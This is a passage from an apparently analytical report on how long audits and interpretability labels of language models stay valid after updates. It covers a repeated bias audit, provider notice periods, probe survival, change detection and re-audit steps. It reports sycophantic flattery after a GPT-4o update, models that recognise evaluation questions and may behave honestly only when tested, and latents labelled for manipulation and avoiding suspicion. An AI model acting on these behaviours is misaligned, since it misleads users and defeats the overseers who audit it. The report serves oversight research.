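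OpenAI had trained the update with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Results from automated tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

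Faults in serving a model can change its output even when nobody intends an update. Anthropic's public incident report *Model output quality* (2025) concerns several such faults in Claude models. According to the notice quoted by Willison (2025), one bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports that the problem affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak and went undetected for weeks. An auditor who tested the model in July would have had no reason to repeat the test in August.

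Safeguards can also determine which model answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that many cybersecurity and biology requests go to less capable models if the safeguards flag them. These rules can change soon after a release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and revised it two days later. *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial copy of the card, records that the company had changed its safeguards so that flagged requests about developing advanced language models now go to an Opus model. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on 12 June and redeployed it on 1 July with a new safety filter. According to Facchini, the weights were unchanged.

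### One audit, repeated after a year

Facchini repeated an audit to test how long its result lasts. The models screened start-ups for a venture capital fund. Each prompt contained the same pitch, for an AI tool that teaches languages, and a founder profile in which only the name, the matching pronouns and the university varied. The 216 profiles combined two genders, six origins, three names for each combination of gender and origin, and two levels of university in each of three countries. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Every model judged each profile 25 times, deciding whether to invest and how many euros.

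Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, in October 2026. In the October round, the models also judged five other pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 calls over 13 months. Only one of the four models in the first round was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1 for the audit, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used.

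The remaining model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a pinned version. It gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, fell from 0.47 to 0.37 for this effect. It fell from 0.30 to zero for the advantage of French names over White American ones. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical. The elite-university effect was 0.38 in the October run, so it changed about ten times as much in a year as in five weeks.

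The evidence for the change comes from a joint test of nine effects, including gender, origin and the university's country, which found a difference between the two years ($p = 0.005$). But the model judged the same 36 names thousands of times, so its answers are not independent. When Facchini treated the names as the units of evidence and corrected for testing nine effects, no single effect had changed significantly. The fall from 0.47 to 0.37 had a corrected $p$ of 0.585. The joint test may also be too lenient, since tests of this kind tend to find too many differences when they rest on only a few dozen units.

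Facchini's records for 2025 include only the model name that the program requested, not the name of the model that answered, so they can't show whether OpenAI served the same weights differently or replaced them. Facchini also ran each 2026 model only twice on this pitch, which is too few runs to establish how much results vary by chance. Claude Fable 5.1's elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although every answer carried the same model name, and Facchini cannot say whether this was a real change or noise.

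The preference for elite universities lasted, appearing in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five developers, but successors could express it differently. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its newer model did so 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who measured only the amount would report that the bias had shrunk by two thirds, when it had mostly shifted to whether founders were funded at all.

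### Notice periods

Facchini also coded 43 passages from the public documents and contracts of the five developers and Together AI. The table shows how much notice each firm says it will give before retiring a generally available model, and what happened to a model in the study.

| Firm | Stated notice | Model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
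| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date published |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice their policies require. Facchini could compare policy with practice only in these two cases, so they don't show how common such shortfalls are. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason.

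None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same or that the firm will announce changes to it. The notice periods appear in documentation that the firms can edit. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026 and recorded this in its changelog, but a customer who looked only at the answers could have missed the change. Facchini was the only person who coded the passages, with help from a language model, but published the list so others can check it.

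### From behaviour to internals

Facchini explains the results with a theory of evidence anchoring, which distinguishes audited properties by whether they belong to a single model or a whole class of models, and by whether the organisation accountable for the system also controls changes to it. The elite preference belongs to the class, while the audit result describes one model that the provider controls. The bias can therefore persist after the evidence about it has expired. Facchini proposes either auditing a developer's successive models as a class, or requiring providers to keep pinned versions stable and identify the model behind every answer. Facchini developed the theory after collecting most of the data for Studies 1 and 2, so these results illustrate it but do not independently test it.

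This audit examined the models' behaviour, not their activations. A concept mapping depends more directly on the weights than behaviour does, so the same change can affect the two kinds of audit differently.

| Change behind the name | Behavioural audit | Labels found on the audited weights |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | May expire | Directions stay put, but features may fire more or less often |
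| New filter on the answers | May expire | Still valid |
| Some requests go to another model | Expires for those requests | Don't apply to those requests |
| Quantization | Often still valid | Most probes survive, but many SAE latents may not |
| New weights | May expire | Need a new test |

Labels can remain valid after a behavioural audit has expired if only the model's surroundings, such as its system prompt, have changed. A reading of the model's goals is less secure than the labels it uses, because a system prompt can change what the model pursues in a conversation without changing any weights. The sycophancy episode involved changes to both the weights and the prompt. Every label needed to be rechecked after the April update, but the prompt that OpenAI added on the Sunday only made it necessary to re-examine how the features behaved.

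Redirecting requests to another model causes more trouble for audits than its share of the traffic suggests. Suppose an auditor validates a probe for dangerous biology requests on the weights of Claude Fable 5.2. The safeguards are most likely to redirect the same requests that activate the probe most strongly, so the probe may work perfectly on the audited weights and still apply to few of the answers given to dangerous requests.

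A behavioural audit is easier to repeat than an audit of a model's internals. Facchini sent the old prompts to the successor models and had comparable results within days, without help from the developers. An outside auditor can't repeat an audit of a closed model's internals once access to the weights has ended. Auditing a class of models doesn't solve the problem either. The finding that "this developer's models represent harmful requests in a form that a linear probe can read" might hold for many versions, but a monitor needs the probe direction for the current version.

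The closest direct evidence on expired explanations comes from much simpler models. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a fraud detector on past card transactions, then trained new detectors on four later periods. Each explanation was a list of the inputs that made a detector flag a transaction. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five most important inputs with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. Old explanations kept much of their relevance for the new detectors but were consistently less faithful than new explanations, and the gap did not grow with time. These detectors are collections of decision trees with no activations, so the size of the gap is not evidence about language models.

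### Which checkpoint did the audit examine?

An audit may describe the wrong checkpoint even on the day a model is released, because developers often test a model before they finish training it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company ran all its evaluations on a "near-final" checkpoint. The later *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives results for the final checkpoint unless it states otherwise, but outside evaluators tested refusals on an early snapshot. Whether the difference matters depends on what training followed. Chopra's experiment showed that training on 50 examples of tool calls can change many SAE readings, so labels checked on a near-final checkpoint may not hold for the final one.

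Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 evaluates the final snapshots unless otherwise specified. Outside testers examined different iterations of the model, some trained to refuse harmful requests and some not. The two names refer to identical weights with different safeguards, so a dictionary of internal concepts made for one also applies to the other, but results from testing how one answers biology questions would not carry over in the same way.

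The checkpoint used to build the dictionary matters as well as the one being tested. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the company trained an SAE, whose latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", on a middle layer of "a post-training snapshot". The snapshot could be the released weights or an earlier stage of post-training. If it was earlier, readers would need to know whether the labels still fitted the released model.

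Developers also keep updating models after publishing their system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an earlier model's launch figures describe the version tested at the time, while the new card's comparison figures for that model may come from later versions. Two cards can therefore correctly report different scores under the same model name.

### What the rules require after a change

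Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, the result of which serves as evidence for up to a year. The stated notice periods are all shorter than a year, as Facchini points out, so a provider can retire or replace the model behind a hiring tool while the audit is still formally valid.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. If such a system is built on another company's general-purpose model, that other company still controls the model, and Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to it. The company that must monitor the system may therefore learn of a change only after it has been made.

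Rules for developers of the most capable models come closer to requiring a new review when a model changes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to update their safety report on a model when a change, such as further post-training, materially undermines their reasons for accepting its risks. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Otherwise, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, but annually rather than when a model changes.

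Words such as "materially" and "substantially" let the developer judge first whether a new report is needed. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, and a developer who made the same mistake today might not think a report was due. These triggers also cover only changes to a model's risks and capabilities, so an update that rotated a labelled direction by 40 degrees without affecting either would not require a new report, even though it could disable a monitor that relies on the label.

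### What an outsider can check

Without the weights, nobody can rerun a probe, but an outsider can find out cheaply whether something has changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the test compares averages over many requests:

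$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{before}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{after}} \right|$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$ and $n$ the number of tokens observed. In the laboratory, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

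The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and two did not reply. The rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate across all endpoints, about 58% would change at least once during the year for which a New York City audit is valid. The rates differed widely, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. OpenAI's endpoints could still have had smaller lasting changes, because outside the laboratory the researchers counted a change only if $S$ exceeded 1, which means that the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

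A second method needs only the text of the answers. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. If the two tokens' scores differ by $\delta$ and the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, is $T$, the leading token has a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta / T}}$$

relative to the other. With an exact tie, $p$ is 50% at any temperature. At $T = 0.001$, an update that moves the scores apart by only 0.01 raises $p$ to more than 99.99%. On an ordinary prompt, where one token already leads by 1, the same update has no visible effect. Chauvin and colleagues used up to five border inputs per endpoint and drew three answers to each every day. If a two-way tie is intact, three answers agree a quarter of the time, so all five prompts give unanimous answers on only about one day in a thousand. If the ties have broken,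 this happens every day.

In 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 endpoints changed in a lasting way. One of these changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Both methods can detect a change but can't identify its cause, which may be a software update that leaves every label intact. Missing a change is a more serious error for safety audits. Sending the letter "x" will never trigger a biology filter, so these tests can miss a change in how a provider redirects dangerous requests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead looks for changes in a model's answers to a fixed set of ordinary prompts, which can be reused after a change. An auditor could build such a set around the concept being audited.

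Other tests check whether an endpoint serves the model it names. If the model's weights are public, an outsider can run a reference copy and compare the answers. One such test, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints, according to *AgentProv* (2026). Methods that identify a model by its characteristic style are less suitable. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that they are designed to recognise a model even after fine-tuning, and that they fail to detect quantized substitutes. A provider can also evade detection by sending only a random share of requests to another model.

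### Version records and weight fingerprints

Providers could settle much of this uncertainty. Facchini proposes that every response include the model identifier requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the system. For internal labels, the useful fingerprint would be a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that changes if any weight changes. An auditor would publish the hash of the checkpoint used for a concept mapping, and anyone could check whether it matches the hash in a later response.

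A matching hash would not be enough to show that a reading of the model's goals is still valid, because Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 would have the same hash but can answer differently. The record would also have to cover the system prompt, the safeguards and any redirection. A different hash would not necessarily mean that the labels are wrong, since a quantized copy has a new hash even if most of the old probes still work on it.

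An auditor also has to trust the provider to report the correct hash in a response. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that hidden marks built into a model in advance can help identify it, but only with the owner's cooperation, so an outside auditor can't add them to a deployed model. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular set of weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues report that one such system, zkLLM, takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for a commercial service. A faster scheme, TOPLOC, checks the computation with a looser kind of fingerprint, but it also depends on the provider's cooperation.

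## How long a reading of a model's goals stays valid

A goal reading depends on several assumptions about the model, and an update can break any of them. Suppose an audit concluded that a model warns users about flawed plans even when the warning will displease them. The reading needs five labelled concepts: "the plan has a flaw", "the user will be displeased", "warning", "praise" and "this is a test". It needs the last one because a model that recognises tests might give honest warnings only during them. After an update, the argument that the reading still holds has six premises:

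1. The labels were right at the audit.
2. The features can still be read from the activations.
3. The features fire on the same inputs as before.
4. The features affect behaviour in the same way.
5. No new feature relevant to the goal has appeared.
6. The deployed model is the one the argument assumes.

The conclusion depends on all six. There is good evidence that most features remain readable, but much weaker evidence that they keep their effect on behaviour.

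### Were the labels right at the audit?

A label that was wrong at the audit is still wrong if nothing has changed since. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment" but says that "failure to do so tells us little". By that standard, a favourable reading like the one in the example is weaker evidence than an unfavourable one. Training that rewards a favourable reading can also make it unreliable, because the training may change the activations without changing the goal.

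Tests on models with deliberately planted flaws are somewhat reassuring. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated auditors their natural language autoencoders to investigate an intentionally misaligned model, the auditors did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. But planted flaws may be unusually easy or hard to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that a planted behaviour's readability depends strongly on how researchers trained it. When they generated one behaviour's training data differently, the behaviour became harder to read and the ranking of the training methods changed. Success in such tests is therefore a better reason to trust an auditor who reports a problem than one who reports none.

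### Can the features still be read, and on the same inputs?

Old probes can fail after a model is updated. In Duan's experiment, 8% of refusal probes and 36% of harmful-request probes lost at least 0.05 AUC after an update. Refitting usually recovered almost all of the loss, so the information was still in the model. Armstrong and colleagues also transferred labelled directions between base and instruction-tuned models. With suitable mapping text, transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment had 93 to 101% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, and a direction for correct answers to science questions had 61 to 92%. This is the best-supported premise of the six, although it may not hold after long reinforcement learning.

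Even a readable feature may fire on different inputs once a model is trained further, as GPT-4o's "toxic persona" latent did after training on bad advice. Gentler training changes less, but it still makes some latents fire on different tokens. An auditor can check whether a feature fires on any given text, but can't anticipate every kind of text that might newly activate it. The evidence that a feature fires on the same inputs as before is therefore limited by the range of texts tested.

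### Do the features still have the same effect?

The main objection comes from Laubrock, who found that models' answers could worsen, improve or even partly reverse while probes could still detect the right answer. Post-training also changed how much weight models gave to other information. When the prompt stated how common AI-written texts were, base models adjusted their answers too little, and most post-trained models adjusted them too much.

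One argument for still trusting the old reading is that post-training mostly adjusts mechanisms the model already has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) supports this in the case of how cues in a prompt bias a model's answers. The researchers recorded which tokens each attention head drew on in one checkpoint, then imposed the same pattern on another. Doing this in a band of middle layers transferred 72 to 73% of the difference in behaviour between the checkpoints for Tulu models and 61 to 62% for OLMo. Doing it in random sets of layers outside the circuit transferred less than 30%.

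This helps an auditor locate a change, but it doesn't ensure that the reading stays valid, because adjusting an old mechanism can be enough to turn honest warnings into flattery. The premise with the weakest support is that a feature keeps its effect after an update. Few experiments have tested this, and none has tested it for a broad goal.

### Has a new goal-relevant feature appeared?

Chat training and narrow fine-tuning seem to add few features, judging by the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma and Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons. But one new feature can invalidate a reading of the model's goals. If the example model learns to recognise paying customers and flatters only them, the old reading no longer holds, even though all five old labels could still be correct.

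Dictionaries easily miss rare features, so the evidence that few new features appear is much stronger than the evidence that no important ones do. The evidence also has little bearing on long reinforcement learning, which may add more new features.

### Is it the same model?

Whether it is safe to assume that a model hasn't changed since its audit depends mainly on who controls the weights. An organisation that hosts its own copy can make sure of it. A customer of a commercial API usually can't, and providers' stated notice periods range from nothing to six months. Facchini points out that an audit result can expire without any sign of it in the result itself or in the model's responses.

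### Durable labels or dated claims

One view is that labels are durable because fine-tuning changes little inside a model. It draws on Zhou and colleagues' 2023 superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model acquires its knowledge in pre-training and later learns mainly which format and style to use. Laubrock considers the results on how models represent a text to be largely consistent with this. Sharma and Trivedi found that a fine-tuned model's layers could still process the earlier model's activations long after the two models' behaviour had diverged. Armstrong and colleagues go further and argue that researchers can reuse interpretability results across models with only a few unlabelled prompts.

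The opposing view is that every reading is a dated claim. Facchini uses that phrase for audits of models that a provider controls, and defines an audit's temporal validity as the period during which its result still accurately describes what users get when they call the model by its identifier.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because most of the evidence for durability concerns labels, while a goal reading is also a claim about behaviour. In Sharma and Trivedi's models, for example, the layers remained compatible with the old activations although the models behaved differently. After a typical round of fine-tuning, it is reasonable to expect "the user will be displeased" to remain readable, but much less reasonable to assume that the model still responds by giving an honest warning.

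### The chance that every concept survives

Even if each label is fairly durable, a reading that needs several is less so. If each of $n$ concepts has a chance $q$ of going stale in an update, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them survive is

$$P = (1 - q)^n$$

For the five concepts in the example, an 8% chance of failure gives $0.92^5$, or 66%. A 36% chance gives $0.64^5$, or 11%.

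These two figures are probably too low for the rates assumed, because failures tend to occur together. Suppose half of all updates are mild, with a 4% failure rate per concept, and half are severe, with a 68% rate. The average failure rate is still 36%, but all five concepts survive 82% of mild updates and 0.3% of severe ones, or 41% of updates overall. If the concepts always failed together, that figure would be 64%. Duan's results suggest that this mixture is realistic, since quantization rarely harmed the probes and fine-tuning often did. An auditor who knows which kind of update took place should use the failure rate for that kind. Half or more of the harmful-request probes failed after fine-tuning, and at a rate of 50%, five independent concepts would all survive only 3% of the time.

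About three quarters of the probes that failed under at least one of QLoRA and ordinary LoRA adapters failed under both. A concept that has survived one round of fine-tuning may therefore be more likely than average to survive the next.

Probe failure rates only roughly indicate how often a reading of a model's goals stops being valid. They come from two fairly small models and from probes for properties of prompts, such as whether a request is harmful. A concept like "the user will be displeased" is broader, and developers may deliberately retrain the behaviour it influences. The cut-off for failure is also arbitrary, since a probe that has lost 0.05 AUC may still be useful, and refitting can often repair it. The rates therefore exaggerate how often a concept is lost, but they leave out cases where the probe still works perfectly and the model uses the concept differently, which is one of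 the main ways a reading fails.

### Counting updates instead of months

An unchanged checkpoint still has the same features a year after the audit, but a model that the developer retrains every few weeks may not. The table extends the example, assuming that failures are independent and nobody rechecks or repairs the labels.

| Failure rate per concept | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 5 updates |
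|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 66% | 43% | 12% |
| 36% | 11% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

Even at the lower rate, a reading made before OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o would have had about a one in eight chance of keeping all its labels. Under a yearly audit schedule, it would still have counted as current for almost all of that period. Facchini therefore recommends tying new audits to the events that change a model.

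If a reading's validity were measured in number of updates, quantizing the weights would count the same as months of reinforcement learning. A sensible rule would therefore set different checks for different kinds of update. Duan suggests revalidating monitors after any fine-tuning and making light spot checks after quantization.

Elapsed time still matters to outsiders who can't see when a model is updated, because the chance that it has been updated grows each month. Users may also begin to send an unchanged model kinds of text that the auditor never tried. The labels then need testing on the new text, though the earlier results still hold for the text the auditor used.

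### Predicting changes from the training data

A developer can sometimes predict which concepts an update will affect before running it. In September 2026, Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, described how Goodfire had done this using OLMo's published training data. The data included Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) had already used SAEs to describe the preferences in such datasets. Goodfire tested whether these descriptions predict what a model will learn.

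The method appears in Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. It relies on an idealised description of preference training, in which the new probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on the old probability and a reward $r$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. If praise adds 0.2 to an answer's reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an answer with praise over an otherwise equally rewarded answer without it by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Even if nobody intended to reward praise, it will be rewarded as long as the preferred answers contain more of it.

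To find such patterns, Bhalla and colleagues ran both answers in each pair through a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet received preference training. An SAE showed which latents fired on each answer, and the researchers grouped related latents into broader concepts. Let $u_i$ be how much more strongly a concept appears in the preferred answer of pair $i$ than in the rejected one. For a group of prompts $S$, such as questions about physics, they computed

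$$\Delta = \text{mean of } u_i \text{ inside } S - \text{mean of } u_i \text{ outside } S$$

If praise is 0.30 stronger in the preferred answers about physics but only 0.05 stronger in those about other topics, the difference $\Delta$ is 0.25. The model should then learn to praise users more when they ask about physics.

After training, the researchers compared these predictions with the changes in the model's answers. Predictions that started from a concept in the answers and looked for where the data favoured it explained about 90% of the variation. Predictions that started from a particular kind of prompt explained 58%, partly because many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data. Goal readings often require the second, harder kind of prediction. In the example, it matters whether the model praises users whose plans are flawed, which is hard to judge from its overall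 rate of praise.

In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, Bhalla and colleagues report that overall sycophancy barely changed after training on Dolci, but the model began to praise users who asked nonsensical, profound-sounding questions about physics. They also predicted that the model would more often recognise questions from well-known evaluation datasets, and it did. An auditor who relied on the label "this is a test" would want to know about that change in advance. To test their method, the researchers planted references to goblins in some of the training data. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and they used the method to trace the behaviour to its source. Removing unwanted behaviours was harder, and they only partly reduced the physics flattery.

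These predictions can't replace a new audit. The method looks for a signal that Goodfire says must already exist in the model before preference training, so it can't anticipate a feature the model lacks. It predicts which concepts will appear in the new model's answers, but not whether a labelled direction has moved. It also requires the training data, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have. A developer could still use the predictions to decide which labels to recheck first.

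Anthropic has similar aims. In its December 2026 statement of priorities, Lindsey's reasons for interpretability research include anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment, explaining misaligned behaviour, and catching it as it happens. The team used to focus on a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and now puts more effort into work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team a year earlier. A commercial model can go through several updates in 18 months, so tools developed on this schedule will have to work on later checkpoints as well as the one they were developed on.

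### A re-audit in order of cost

An auditor can begin with cheap checks. They can show that something has changed, but passing them doesn't establish that the reading still holds.

The easiest check is to identify the weights, ideally by comparing their hash with the one recorded at the audit. If the weights, system prompt, safeguards and routing are all the same, the old reading is as valid as it was then. If only the system prompt has changed, the directions are still valid, and the auditor can go straight to testing when the features fire and what they do.

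If the weights have changed, the next step is to run the frozen probes on the saved test texts with the old alarm thresholds. This takes one pass through the model and no new labels. When there are too many probes to test at once, Duan's predictor can help choose which to test first, though Duan recommends it only for triage, not for certifying a probe as safe. Testing only the layers that changed most may not be enough. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning changed later layers most, but it treats the size of a change and its importance to behaviour as separate questions.

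Probes that fail need refitting, or realignment if the labelled texts are no longer available. Realignment requires some care, because a probe and a steering direction need different maps. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the rules. If $M$ maps old activations to new ones and $N$ maps new ones to old, a steering direction $d$ and a probe $w$ become

$$d_{\mathrm{new}} = M d, \qquad w_{\mathrm{new}} = N^\top w$$

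Suppose an update doubles the first of two coordinates, so the activation (3, 4) becomes (6, 4). The steering direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). The new probe gives 7 on the new activation, as the old probe did on the old one. Using (2, 1) as the probe would give 16.

Searching for new features takes more work because it usually means training a crosscoder or another dictionary on both checkpoints, although comparing neurons one by one avoids that training. The auditor also has to choose the earlier checkpoint carefully, since *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the results of comparing activations depend on the reference model. For the example reading, the most useful reference is the checkpoint on which the auditor found the five labels. The search should include conversations about flawed plans, because a feature that fires only in those conversations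 might never appear in a sample of ordinary text.

The last step is to repeat the causal tests on both checkpoints. In the example, the auditor would collect business plans with known flaws and count each model's warnings with and without the feature "the user will be displeased". If the feature's effect has reversed, the reading is wrong, even if all five probes passed. These tests take the most work, since someone has to write suitable prompts and judge the answers. They also test the premise with the least evidence, so an auditor with time for only one of the laborious steps should usually choose this one.
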